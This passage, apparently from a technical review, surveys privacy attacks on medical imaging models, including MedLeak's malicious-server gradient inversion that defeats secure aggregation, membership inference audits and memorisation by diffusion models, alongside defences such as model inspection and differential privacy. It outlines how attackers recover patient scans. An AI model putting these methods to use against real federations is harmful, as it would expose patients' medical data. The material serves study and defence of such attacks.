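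Encryption has little effect on accuracy because it adds no deliberate noise, but it takes extra computing and makes the messages larger. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption* (2026), which covers models of heart-disease risk, an encrypted update was 1.8 KB for a simple statistical model and about 5.4 MB for a neural network. Encrypting the network's update took 0.013 seconds. In *FedHENet* (2026), which used everyday photographs, encryption made messages 2.25 times as large and added less than 5% to the computing time.

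The burden of encryption can also move from the hospitals to the server. *Federated Learning* (2025) describes a hybrid scheme that cut encryption time from 3.2 to 0.33 seconds and halved total traffic compared with ordinary homomorphic encryption, but made the server's work much slower. Accuracy was 98.9% without encryption, 98.0% with the ordinary scheme and 97.6% with the hybrid.

Large imaging models take more resources to protect. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Vision Transformer Learning Leveraging Lightweight Homomorphic Encryption in Medical AI* (2025) reports that an encrypted gradient takes up 9,794 KB per image. Its method reduces this to 326 KB by having hospitals encrypt and send a 768-number summary of each image instead. *A Selective Homomorphic Encryption Approach for Faster Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2025) describes the overhead of full encryption as prohibitive.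 Its method encrypts only part of each update and protects the rest with noise and scrambling, so an attacker has more to study if the designers encrypt the wrong part.

Hospitals have capable computers and usually exchange one update per round, so full encryption is probably practical for many federations. The overhead matters more when a model is very large or when hospitals send data for every image.

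### How MedLeak gets around the sum

Secure aggregation ensures that the server receives only the sum of the hospitals' updates, but the server still supplies the model they train. Shi and colleagues alter that model to control what goes into the sum.

In MedLeak, a malicious server puts an extra component with fully connected layers in front of the normal network. An attacker can sometimes recover an image from such layers by simple division. A batch of images would ordinarily mix together in these layers, but the server sets up the component so that each image remains separable. It sends this version to the hospital it wants to attack and sends the other hospitals a version whose updates for the component are always zero.

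If hospital A is the target, the sum for the extra component is 5 + 0 + 0. The masks cancel as they should, and the total is A's update.

Shi and colleagues simulated five hospitals that used secure aggregation. Each hospital trained for five local steps before sending its update. The attacker had a tenth of each collection's training set and tried to recover other images from the same collection. The researchers counted an image as recovered if its SSIM was above 0.9 and its PSNR above 20 dB.

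| Images held by the target | Chest X-rays, 28 × 28 pixels | Chest X-rays, 224 × 224 pixels | Brain MRI, 224 × 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 95.1% | 96.2% |
| 200 | 96.0% | 89.1% | 87.0% |
| 300 | 95.7% | 88.0% | 84.5% |
| 400 | 95.5% | 86.4% | 80.4% |
| 500 | 96.4% | 81.0% | 79.6% |

The recovery rate fell as the target's collection grew, because more images shared the same part of the component and mixed together. Even so, the attacker recovered about 405 of 500 full-size chest X-rays in under ten seconds. FedLeak, which has to search for each image, took about 20 minutes per update. Slides from Shi and colleagues' talk show the attack recovering 34 brain scans from a batch of 36.

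The recovered images were practically exact copies. The average SSIM was 0.99 in every test, and the lowest average PSNR was 87 dB, or an error of about a hundredth of one step on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. These averages almost certainly leave out the failures, since an average SSIM of 0.99 is hard to reach if a fifth of the images scored below 0.9. The copies also preserved small marks and notations on the scans, so the attack would expose any patient details a hospital had left on an X-ray.

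To check whether the recovered X-rays were medically useful, Shi and colleagues ran a COVID-19 classifier on the originals and the copies. The AUROC was 0.969 on the originals and 0.966 on the copies. Sensitivity was about the same (93.0% and 93.8%), but specificity fell from 97.0% to 88.6%. Near-perfect copies should give almost identical predictions, so the recovered set probably included some failed reconstructions. An attacker could still diagnose most of the patients without their labels.

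Conditions that weaken other attacks made little difference to MedLeak. Increasing the number of hospitals from 5 to 25 had no effect, and increasing local training from one pass through the data to nine reduced recovery only slightly. Valadi and colleagues' reassuring retest doesn't apply to MedLeak, because they assumed that the server would not alter the model.

Shi and colleagues did not test skin images, but the attack would probably work on dermoscopic images, since it relies on arithmetic instead of a search and an attacker can download thousands of similar images. Their test was easier than a real attack because they drew the sample from the same collection as the target's images. In a real attack, the hospital's equipment and patients might differ from those in any public collection.

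Homomorphic encryption should stop MedLeak if only the hospitals can decrypt the sum, because the attacker has to read the sum. It no longer protects against the attack if one of the hospitals runs the server, since that hospital also has the key.

### Inspecting the model before training

Shi and colleagues recommend that hospitals check the model they receive from the server. The simplest check is to agree on the network's architecture in advance and reject any model that differs. MedLeak's extra component would be hard to miss because, to keep 500 greyscale images of 224 by 224 pixels separate, its first layer alone would need about 25 million weights, more than twice as many as the whole of ResNet18.

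A hospital may be protected even if it doesn't inspect the model. *Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) points out that when a hospital loads the server's weights into its own copy of the agreed network, standard software either reports an error or ignores any extra layers. This protects only hospitals that build the network from their own code, because the altered model will load normally if the server supplies both the code and the weights.

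Hospitals also have to choose to make such checks. No production federated learning software requires them, according to *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* (Parampottupadam, Martínez Mora and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recovered 27% to 75% of sentences exactly by adding a component that made up only 1.4% of the model.

A server can still change the weights of a fixed architecture, and the attack in *ARES* requires only that. Fixing the architecture also doesn't help if the agreed design leaks, as ResNet18 did when Valadi and colleagues moved its normalisation layers. But it does force a malicious server to hide its changes in the weights of a network the hospitals know.

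Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested whether hospitals could find such changes. They used four attacks that keep the agreed architecture, including one by several of the MedLeak researchers. Two of the attacks set weights by fixed rules, and the other two learn the changes through training. The hospital runs three checks:

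- It looks for regular patterns in the weights that ordinary training would almost never produce.
- It compares the new model's errors on its own images with those of the last model it trained. The learned attacks made accuracy on local data collapse.
- It compares the sizes of the gradients the two models produce, because one of the learned attacks makes them unusually small.

The checks detected every attack in all 22 combinations of attack, dataset and federation size, with ten runs of each. In federations of 100 participants, the false alarm rate was at most 0.9%. With ten participants, which is closer to the size of a hospital federation, it reached 34% in one combination and 24% in another. More conservative settings reduced these rates to about 4% and still detected nearly every attack.

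Even a 4% false alarm rate would make a hospital stop training for no reason about eight times in 200 rounds, and staff might then ignore a real alarm. The checks for rule-based attacks also call for the hospital to notify the server, although warning the other hospitals would make more sense.

These results show that the checks catch known attacks. Carletti and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the checks and designed the model to pass them. They also used small everyday photographs and pictures of digits and clothing, so the false alarm rate for medical images is unknown.

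Another approach is to look for odd gradients, where one image dominates the batch. If $g_i$ is the gradient that image *i* alone produces in a layer, the hospital calculates

$$\frac{\max_i \lVert g_i\rVert}{\sum_i \lVert g_i\rVert-\max_i \lVert g_i\rVert}$$

for every layer and takes the highest value. Four images with gradients of length 2 give 2/6, or 0.33. If one has length 12 and the others 1, the value is 12/3, or 4, which is above the usual warning level of 1.

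Wang and Li found that this check misses an attack that adds a layer to the front of ResNet18. The check's value stayed close to 0, although the added weights followed a pattern that anyone looking at them would have noticed. That attack keeps many images separable at once, so no single image dominates. MedLeak works on the same principle, so the gradient check would probably miss it too.

Wang and Li's own check trains the received model for five steps on 128 local images and looks for abnormal changes in the layers that attackers usually target. The check takes less than a second. Their detailed results cover an attack that the simple gradient check already catches, so they are weak evidence that the new check finds attacks that are harder to detect.

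Both research teams consider learned changes the hardest to find in the weights. Wang and Li argue that the leading attack of this kind would rarely work in practice, because it needs batch normalisation and a single training step per update. This is less reassuring for hospitals than for other users, since many medical models still use ResNet18, which has batch normalisation. However, a hospital can always train for several steps per update, which overwrites the server's changes.

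The first round is the hardest to check. Shi and colleagues point out that a new network's weights are random, so there is no normal behaviour to compare them with. Carletti and colleagues left the first round out of their main experiments, partly because the hospitals themselves may supply the starting weights. Having the hospitals supply them would be a sensible precaution, as would starting from a public model that each hospital downloads separately.

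MedLeak also requires the server to send the target hospital a different model from the one it sends the others. Hospitals could exchange a short digital fingerprint of the model they received and stop if the fingerprints differ. The server could respond by sending every hospital the same altered model. It would then recover images from the whole federation but would not know which hospital each came from, making the patients harder to identify.

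*PRoVeFL* (2026) divides the server's work among two or more servers and assumes that at least one is honest. Federations can also add noise to the updates before the server combines them.

### A curious fellow hospital

Checks on the server's model don't protect a hospital from the other hospitals, which receive the combined model after every round. In a master's thesis at North Carolina State University, Wilson showed that this can be enough to recover other participants' images. The attacker takes part in two consecutive rounds and compares the two models. If $W^{(t)}$ is the model in round *t* and $\eta$ is the step size, the average gradient of all the participants is

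$$g_{\text{avg}} = \frac{W^{(t)}-W^{(t+1)}}{\eta}$$

For example, if a weight falls from 0.50 to 0.47 with a step size of 0.1, its average gradient was 0.3. The attacker then treats the whole federation as one large participant and searches for a set of images that would produce this gradient. Finally, a diffusion model sharpens the recovered images.

The attacker follows the protocol throughout, so neither the server nor the other hospitals could easily notice the attack. Secure aggregation doesn't help, because the attack uses only the combined model. A server could use the same method on a masked sum without altering the model. *PRoVeFL* also lists comparing successive models as one of the threats from participants.

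Wilson tested the attack on everyday photographs and handwritten digits, with 16 images per participant and three training steps per round. Reconstructions were recognisable with two, four and eight participants, although their quality declined as participants were added. With 16 participants, some images were clear but others were distorted or unrecognisable. Dividing the images unevenly between participants made almost no difference, so a small hospital would not be safer or more exposed just because of its size.

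The attacker needs the step size and the total number of images, but it can guess both by trying different values until its own images appear among the reconstructions. They should appear because they are part of the combined update.

The other assumptions are harder to meet in a hospital federation. Every participant reused one small batch at every training step, whereas even the smallest Vienna site in FLamby would make six steps on different batches. Wilson also attacked after the first round, and the method works best on simple networks that have had little training. FedLeak, which Fan and colleagues tested on pretrained networks, was ineffective when just three updates were summed.

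Wilson's results therefore don't show that a typical federation of five or more hospitals would leak patient images to its members. The risk is greatest when a few hospitals train on very small collections, as they might for a rare disease.

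## The 2026 patient-level audit of finished models

When training ends, each hospital keeps the finished model and may let doctors or other organisations use it. Anyone who can query the model can attempt membership inference, which tests whether a particular patient's record was in the training data. The attacker must already have the record, so this attack does not rebuild an image.

In June 2026, Moritz Knolle of the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and colleagues in Munich, London and Potsdam published a study in *Nature* of how well this attack works on medical models. According to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, earlier studies had found the attack no better than chance, but they had measured only the average risk across all patients. Knolle's team measured the risk for each patient. The attack failed on much of the data but linked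 some patients to a model with almost 100% certainty (TUM's *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026)).

### Comparing the model with others that never saw the record

A model usually gives the correct diagnosis a higher probability when the record was in its training data. The simplest attack therefore guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's error on it is small. This works badly because a model will classify a typical mole correctly whether or not it trained on that image. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tested this attack on everyday photographs. It was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the smallest errors, where it should have been most reliable.

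A better attack takes into account how easy the record is. Knolle compares the probability from the hospital's model with the probability from a model of his own that has never seen the record. Carlini and colleagues train many such models, some with the record and some without it, and ask which group the hospital's model resembles more. If *s* is the model's score on the record, they calculate

$$\Lambda = \frac{p(s \mid \text{trained with the record})}{p(s \mid \text{trained without it})}$$

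and a large value suggests membership.

Some records are much easier to detect than others. If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve, the attack's AUROC for a single record is

$$\theta = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{in}}-\mu_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{in}}^2+\sigma_{\text{out}}^2}}\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the scores with the record (in) and without it (out), and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Suppose that both standard deviations are 1. For an ordinary mole, the average score might be 4.2 with the image and 4.0 without it, which gives 0.56, or little better than guessing. For a rare lesion that models misdiagnose unless they have trained on it, the averages might be 4.0 and −1.0, which gives 0.9998.

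An average over all patients can hide such cases. An attack that identified 10 patients in a group of 10,000 with certainty and guessed at random for the rest would be right 50.05% of the time. An attack that was right 50.05% of the time for every patient would have the same average, but it would be useless against any of them. Knolle told Physics World that "privacy that only works on average has little meaning".

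### What the attacker needs and what the audit found

According to TUM, an attacker needs access to the model, for example through a hospital's network. The attacker also needs the patient's record, perhaps from a cyberattack, and computers running models trained on the same type of data. Another hospital in a federation already has the finished model and suitable images for training its own models. If it has treated the same patient, it may have the record too. Secure aggregation doesn't prevent such an attack, because the attack doesn't use the updates.

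Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, followed Knolle's design and trained 200 models, each on a random half of the same patients, so every patient was in exactly 100 of them. An outside attacker would probably do worse than an auditor, because they would have to train on images from other hospitals, and those models would be a less accurate guide to how the target model behaves. The audit is therefore closer to the worst case than to a typical attack, which suits a hospital deciding whether to release a model.

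The team audited models trained on seven medical datasets, including one of 21,799 electrocardiograms and one of 377,110 chest X-rays. Digital Health Insights' *In AI training data, underrepresented populations face greater privacy risks* (2026) reports that the data also included dermatology images. Larger models exposed more patients. The article reports that near-perfect attacks were possible on 1 in 10,000 patients in the smallest datasets and 1 in 10 in the largest models. Because the first figure is tied to dataset size and the second to model size, they don't show how much of the increase comes from model size alone.

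The researchers want developers to assess the risk to individual patients before releasing a model, strictly control access to it, and use differential privacy during training.

### How often a positive result is right

Even an accurate test can be wrong most of the time if few of the people tested were in the training data. Studies often assume that half were. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, consider this unrealistic, since the members might be a hospital's patients and the non-members everyone else in the city. They recommend reporting the share of positive results that are correct, known as the positive predictive value:

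$$\text{PPV} = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

Here *p* is the share of candidates who were in the training data (members), *t* is the share of members the attack correctly flags, and *f* is the share of non-members it wrongly flags.

Suppose an attacker has records from 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 (1%) were in the training data. The attack flags 10% of these members and 0.01% of the non-members. That is 100 members and about 10 non-members, so a flagged person is about 91% likely to be a member. The attack exposes those 100 members even though it misses the other 900.

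Now suppose the attack catches 80% of members and wrongly flags 20% of non-members. It flags 800 members and 19,800 non-members, so fewer than 4% of its positive results are correct, even though it looks much stronger on average. This is why Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting how many members an attack catches at a very low false alarm rate.

The result depends just as much on the share of candidates who were in the training data. If only 0.1% were, the 91% falls to about 50%. An attacker can raise it again by narrowing the candidates, for instance to people who attended the skin clinic that supplied the images.

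### Why membership can reveal a diagnosis

Knowing that someone was in a training set reveals little about them if the set covers a broad population. In Ntumba's announcement of the study for Imperial College London, Ben Glocker, one of the researchers, contrasts this with models trained on data from people who share a disease, where membership reveals medical information.

In the German melanoma study described earlier, doctors had suspected melanoma in every patient, and 38% of the slides showed invasive melanoma. Anyone who learned that a person was in that study would know about the suspicion and could estimate that person's chance of melanoma at about 38%. Some models are trained only on melanoma patients, for example to predict whether the cancer will spread, so membership in their training data reveals the diagnosis.

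How much an attacker gains by learning that a record was in the training data depends on what the record already shows. A dermoscopic close-up of an obvious melanoma already shows the diagnosis, so the attacker learns little more, but a blood test usually doesn't show it. TUM gives the example of a model that uses blood tests to predict whether cancer immunotherapy will work. Someone with a stolen blood test could use the model to learn that the patient probably has or had cancer. Knolle imagines a cured patient whose insurer later obtains this information and charges more, without the patient ever finding out why.

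*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025), which covers models trained on health records, takes a less alarmed view. It notes that the attacker must already know a lot about the person, and argues that detecting membership does not alone indicate a privacy risk, especially if the training data was de-identified. This argument is reasonable for a model trained on all of a hospital's patients but less convincing for one trained on a disease cohort, because removing names from the training data does not hinder an attacker who already has a named copy of the record.

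### Which patients are most exposed

The audit found that some groups were over-exposed, including people with rare diseases, racial minorities and the less common gender in a dataset, according to Nature Asia's *Privacy risks from medical AI models* (2026). In one emergency department dataset, according to Digital Health Insights, records from Black patients were 31% more common in the highest-risk group than in the whole dataset, records from cancer patients 18% more common, and records from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, 126% more common.

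If the highest-risk group is the top 1% of records, the Medicaid figure means that a Medicaid patient's record had about a 2.3% chance of being in it. That is more than twice the average patient's chance, though most Medicaid patients were not at extreme risk.

A possible explanation is that the models encode race, sex or age, and that this makes some patients stand out. Askari and Golnari tested this on two public chest X-ray collections, sampling 15,000 patients from each. They trained small classifiers to detect disease using features from three foundation models. With features from RAD-DINO, a model made for radiology, a simple classifier could also tell a patient's sex almost perfectly and age group with an AUROC of 0.90 in the CheXpert collection.

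Yet patients whose demographics were easier to read were no easier to identify as members of the training set. Across 72 comparisons on CheXpert, the correlation between the two was never stronger than 0.035. In the other collection, the only clear exceptions linked stronger age encoding to less leakage. The researchers then erased the demographic information that a linear classifier could read, but the attack's AUROC on the most exposed model barely changed, from 0.907 to 0.913. The erasure was incomplete, since a more flexible classifier could still recover sex, but it did make diagnosis fairer. Before erasure, the rate at which one foundation model wrongly called sick patients healthy differed by 16.7 percentage points between under-40s and the largest age group. Afterward, the gap was 5.4 points.

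Leakage changed with the size of the classifier and how long it trained. The table shows results for RAD-DINO on CheXpert. "Units" are the neurons in the classifier's middle layer, and a pass is one run through the training data.

| Classifier | Diagnostic AUROC | Attack AUROC | Members caught at 0.1% false alarms | Patients with an individual attack AUROC of 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 30 passes | 0.779 | 0.694 | 3.0% | 1.4% |
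| 8 units, 30 passes | 0.665 | 0.552 | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 512 units, 5 passes | 0.770 | 0.694 | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| 512 units, 30 passes | 0.770 | 0.907 | 12.6% | 59.3% |

Training the largest classifier for 30 passes instead of five did not improve diagnosis, but it raised the share of highly exposed patients from 2.9% to 59.3%. Stopping early can therefore reduce exposure with little or no loss in diagnostic performance. With another foundation model on the second collection, it lowered diagnostic AUROC by about 0.02. RAD-DINO's developers had included CheXpert in its original training data, so Askari and Golnari treat these figures as an upper bound.

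Within a given model, the most exposed patients tended to have several abnormalities, rare ones, or X-rays unlike anyone else's. These traits explained only part of the variation, but they suggest that small groups may have been over-represented in Knolle's audit because a group with few members in the data contains more records that look unusual. Askari and Golnari report that Knolle's team also attributed part of the effect to group size. If so, collecting more data from these groups would reduce their risk, while hiding their race or age from the model would not. But the X-ray study tested small classifiers on fixed features, so its findings may not hold for models that hospitals train end to end.

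### Several models from the same skin images

Hospitals often train more than one model on the same images. In *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained three models on HAM10000, a public collection of dermoscopic images, to predict the diagnosis, the patient's age and the lesion's location. They kept all images of each lesion either in the training data or outside it.

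| Model attacked | Performance on its task | Attack AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 71.8% accuracy | 0.738 |
| Age | Average error of 13.4 years | 0.521 |
| Body location | 29.1% accuracy | 0.829 |
| All three together | | 0.886 |

Combining the models helps because each gives separate evidence about the same image. Suppose one model's answer is three times as likely for a member as for a non-member, and another's is twice as likely. If the two are independent, the combined answers are six times as likely. Models trained on the same images tend to make related mistakes, so the gain is smaller in practice. Huang and colleagues proved that an attacker who uses all the evidence optimally never does worse with an extra model. A hospital that audits each model separately could therefore underestimate the risk of releasing them all.

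The three models performed poorly, which probably made the attack easier. The location model was right on fewer than a third of new images and leaked the most, a sign that it had memorised its training images instead of learning a general pattern. About two-thirds of HAM10000's images show ordinary moles, so the diagnosis model did only a little better than one that always answered "mole". The AUROCs are averages, so they don't show whether the attack could identify any particular skin patient with near certainty.

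### Generative models that copy patient scans

Unlike a diagnostic classifier, which outputs probabilities, a generative model outputs images, and some of them can be copies of its training data. Hospitals and researchers use such models to make synthetic scans to share in place of real ones. In *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data*, Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on CT scans of coronary arteries, MRI scans of knees and brains, and chest X-rays. They generated as many synthetic images as there were training images. On average, 37.2% of the training images had a copy among the synthetic ones, and 68.7% of the synthetic images were copies.

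To find copies, the researchers trained a network to turn each image into a short list of numbers that changes little when the image is flipped, slightly rotated or brightened. They counted a synthetic image as a copy if it was closer to a training image than 95% of the nearest matches from a separate set of real images. Two experts then checked 50 of the X-ray copies, and each rejected six. Of the remaining 44, one expert judged six to be exact copies apart from changes such as rotation or contrast, and the other judged 13 to be. They found small differences in the others, such as missing vessels or wires.

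This kind of leak can expose a patient whose record the attacker has never seen. The scan is still unnamed, though, and the attacker has to work out which synthetic images are copies of real scans. Membership inference can help by testing each generated image and keeping those that appear to be from the training data. *Frequency-Calibrated Membership Inference Attacks on Medical Image Diffusion Models* (2025) develops a test for this type of model that measures how accurately the model can reconstruct a scan, adjusting for how difficult the scan is to reconstruct.

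*Can Diffusion Models Generalize?* (Dombrowski and Kainz, 2026) points out that diffusion models also tend to learn rare diseases and uncommon ethnicities poorly. Patients from those groups could therefore have their scans copied and still benefit less from the synthetic data.

Dar and colleagues found that copying increased with longer training and that the share of memorised images fell as the training set grew. Randomly flipping and slightly rotating the X-rays during training cut the share of memorised images from 32.6% to 5.6%. The researchers' detector also wrongly flagged 5.9% of X-rays that the model had never trained on, so many of the remaining "copies" may be false alarms. Flipping and rotating helped less on the smallest collection, 242 CT scans, where the share fell only from 40.5% to 36.0% for one of the two diffusion models they tested.

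## Differential privacy tested on skin-lesion images

Knolle's team wanted developers to use differential privacy, which protects individual records but lowers accuracy. Researchers have measured both effects on the skin-lesion dataset HAM10000, where privacy budgets that give a meaningful guarantee greatly reduce accuracy.

### What the privacy budget limits

Suppose a hospital could train the same model many times, both with one patient's image and without it. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible results,

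$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

For example, $S$ could be all the models that give a particular mole a melanoma score above 0.9. If 10% of training runs without the patient's image produce such a model, then at ε = 1 and δ = 0, at most 27% of runs with the image can. The privacy budget, ε, limits how far apart the two percentages can be. δ is a small allowance for cases that exceed this limit, and developers usually keep it below one divided by the number of records.

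The same limit applies to membership inference. Ignoring δ, an attacker who starts with a probability $p$ that a patient was in the training data can end with a probability of at most

$$\frac{p\,e^{\varepsilon}}{p\,e^{\varepsilon}+1-p}$$

| Budget | Starting from 50% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| ε = 3 | 95% | 17% |
| ε = 8 | 99.97% | 97% |

An attacker who starts with even odds remains unsure at ε = 1, but the guarantee allows near certainty at ε = 8. These are upper limits, and real attacks usually fall well short of them. The limits hold for every record, including unusual ones that an average would hide, and against all attackers, regardless of their computing power or outside information.

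The definition also limits the share of members an attack can catch to $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the false alarm rate, plus δ. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, an attack can catch at most 0.27% of members when ε = 1, whereas Askari and Golnari caught 12.6% on their largest unprotected classifier. When ε = 8, the limit is above 100%, so it doesn't restrict the attack.

### Clipping, noise and counting

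Developers usually get this guarantee by changing each training step:

1. The hospital draws a random batch, giving every image the same chance $q$ of being in it.
2. It computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each image and shortens any that is longer than a chosen limit $C$.
3. It adds up the shortened gradients, adds random noise to every entry of the sum, and divides by the expected batch size $B$.
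4. Software called a privacy accountant works out how much of the budget the steps so far have used.

The first three steps give the update

$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_i g_i\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)+\text{noise}\right)$$

where the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of $\sigma C$. The noise multiplier σ controls the strength of the protection.

If each image's gradient is limited to length 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, shrinks to (0.6, 0.8), while a gradient of (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, is unchanged. No image can then move the sum by more than 1, so noise of about that size can hide whether any one image was included. The sum of a large batch can be far longer than 1, so the same noise distorts it less, which is why private training works better with large batches.

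The accountant is necessary because a server that received 100 noisy copies of the same gradient could average them and cut the noise tenfold. Random batches help because an image uses none of the privacy budget in the steps that leave it out. According to *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026), a step that would use ε of the budget on the whole dataset uses only $\ln(1+q(e^{\varepsilon}-1))$ on a random share $q$. A step with ε = 1 therefore uses about 0.017 when each image has a 1% chance of being included.

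Small datasets benefit less from this rule because a batch of a given size is a larger share of the data. They also tend to need more passes, and both effects require more noise.

Private training also rules out batch normalisation, because that layer mixes the images in a batch and leaves no separate gradient to clip for each image (Tayebi Arasteh, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026, *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis*). A hospital has to replace those layers, which also removes the running averages that Hatamizadeh's team used to recover X-rays.

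### The results at each budget

In *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on three medical image collections at several privacy budgets. They merged HAM10000's diagnoses into two groups, 1,954 lesions that needed immediate treatment and 8,061 that did not. The other two collections were RadImageNet, with over 1.3 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images, and a set of 131 liver CT scans on which the model had to outline the liver and any tumours.

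The score for the two classification tasks is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0% for guessing and 100% for a perfect classifier. The score for the liver scans is the Dice score, which measures overlap with an expert's outline. The two "limit" columns give the highest possible success rate of a reconstruction attack under two sets of theoretical assumptions, and the last column gives the success rate of an attack the team ran.

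| Data | Budget | Score | Worst-case limit | Relaxed limit | Actual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | ε = 1 | 15.6% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0% |
| | ε = 8 | 37.5% | 1.22% | 0.04% | 0% |
| | ε = 20 | 42.8% | 22.3% | 0.78% | 0% |
| | ε = 10⁹ | 52.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | None | 51.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| RadImageNet | ε = 1 | 65.0% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0% |
| | ε = 8 | 68.8% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0% |
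| | ε = 32 | 70.0% | 13.2% | 3.96% | 0% |
| | ε = 10¹² | 70.8% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | None | 71.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Liver CT | ε = 1 | Liver 42.8%, tumour 1.0% | 1.66% | 0.97% | 0% |
| | ε = 8 | Liver 74.7%, tumour 3.0% | 18.0% | 3.68% | 0% |
| | ε = 20 | Liver 79.1%, tumour 5.6% | 74.2% | 27.4% | 0% |
| | ε = 10⁹ | Liver 91.2%, tumour 29.7% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | None | Liver 91.6%, tumour 28.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

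In the worst case, the attacker has the true image among a set of candidates and only has to pick it out. In the relaxed case, the attacker lacks the image but has a method that either rebuilds it perfectly or fails, and the attacker must judge which happened.

The HAM10000 scores are easier to interpret as sensitivity and specificity. On this mix of lesions, a model with 80% for both would have an MCC of about 51%, close to the unprotected model's. With 73% for both, the MCC would be about 38%, similar to the model's at ε = 8, and with 60% it would be about 16%, similar to the model's at ε = 1. Different combinations of sensitivity and specificity can give the same MCC, but if sensitivity fell by seven points, the model would miss 35 more of every 500 melanomas, by the calculation used for the German study.

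On RadImageNet, which is over 100 times larger than the skin-lesion dataset, the model kept about 90% of its non-private score even at ε = 1. Results were worst for liver tumours, which the model barely found at any privacy budget up to ε = 20, though it also did poorly on them without privacy.

### Whether enormous budgets stop reconstruction

Ziller's team concluded that differential privacy with very large privacy budgets makes reconstruction impossible with negligible loss of performance, and that training on sensitive data without any differential privacy is "negligent".

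Like MedLeak, the researchers' attack puts two fully connected layers in front of the network, but the server also sets the batch size to one so that dividing the gradients gives a single image. The study's preprint, *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* (2023), assumes that the attacker may know the size of the images but nothing about their contents. The researchers counted an image as recovered if its SSIM was above 0.8. Without noise, they recovered nearly every image almost perfectly.

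The attack recovered no images at ε = 10⁹, although the formal guarantee at that budget is worthless. The table lists a noise multiplier of only 0.02 for HAM10000 at that budget, but this is enough because the gradient is spread over so many entries. If a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels produces a gradient of length $C$, spread evenly over 150,528 entries, each entry has a size of about $C/\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or $C/388$. The noise in each entry is $C/50$, almost eight times larger, so the division used to reconstruct the image returns mostly noise.

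Membership inference is much easier at the same noise level. An attacker who already has the image can compute its gradient, multiply it entry by entry with the noisy one, and add up the products. The signal adds up over all 150,528 entries, while most of the noise cancels. After dividing by $C$, the total is about $C$ if the image was in the batch and about 0 if it was not, with a standard deviation of only $0.02C$, so the two cases are 50 standard deviations apart. At the noise multiplier of 0.92 for ε = 1, they are only 1.1 standard deviations apart in a single step, so the attacker often can't tell whether the image was in the batch.

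Ziller and colleagues accept that very large privacy budgets do not protect against membership inference. They consider that attack of little practical relevance because the attacker must already have the record. Knolle's later audit undermines this view, at least for models trained on people who share a disease, because membership in the training set reveals the diagnosis.

A learned prior also makes the reconstruction claim less certain. In *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models* (2024), Schwethelm, Kaiser and colleagues, including Ziller and Knolle, treated the noisy gradient as a noisy image and used a diffusion model to remove the noise. They measured protection by the ratio of the largest allowed gradient to the noise. On everyday photographs and faces, reconstructions were unrelated to the originals at ratios of 5 or less. At around 20, they shared broad features such as colours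 or the person's gender, and at higher ratios they resembled the originals more closely.

By the same measure, Ziller's noise levels for HAM10000 give ratios of about 2 at ε = 8, 2.5 at ε = 20 and 50 at ε = 10⁹. An attack with a learned prior would probably fail at the two ordinary budgets but succeed at ε = 10⁹. Schwethelm and colleagues did not test skin images. Their attack weakened when the diffusion model was trained on a different kind of image, but an attacker can download many dermoscopic images to train one for skin lesions.

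They also found that attackers can tell which details to trust by generating several versions from the same noisy picture. Features that stay the same across versions probably come from the patient's image, and the model added the rest.

The claim that privacy protection has a negligible effect on performance is better supported. The HAM10000 model scored 52.0% at ε = 10⁹ and 51.7% without privacy, and the difference over five runs each was not statistically significant. However, scores varied enough between runs that a real loss of two or three points could have gone undetected. On RadImageNet, the protected model scored one point lower, a statistically significant difference.

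"Negligent" is too strong a word for a hospital that leaves out noise. A little noise blocks a simple attack and has few drawbacks, so a hospital has little reason to omit it. But the hospital could also block this attack by refusing altered models, and even without noise, the researchers recovered fewer than 5% of the RadImageNet images in normal batches of 3,328. They warn that future attacks could come closer to the theoretical limits and that their results don't justify arbitrarily high budgets. A hospital that adopts ε = 10⁹ should say that its noise defeats known attacks, not that patients are protected by the proof, which guarantees no meaningful protection at that level.

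### One image or one patient

Ziller's guarantee covers each image, but some patients have several images in HAM10000. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, describes image-level protection as appropriate if each person contributes at most one image.

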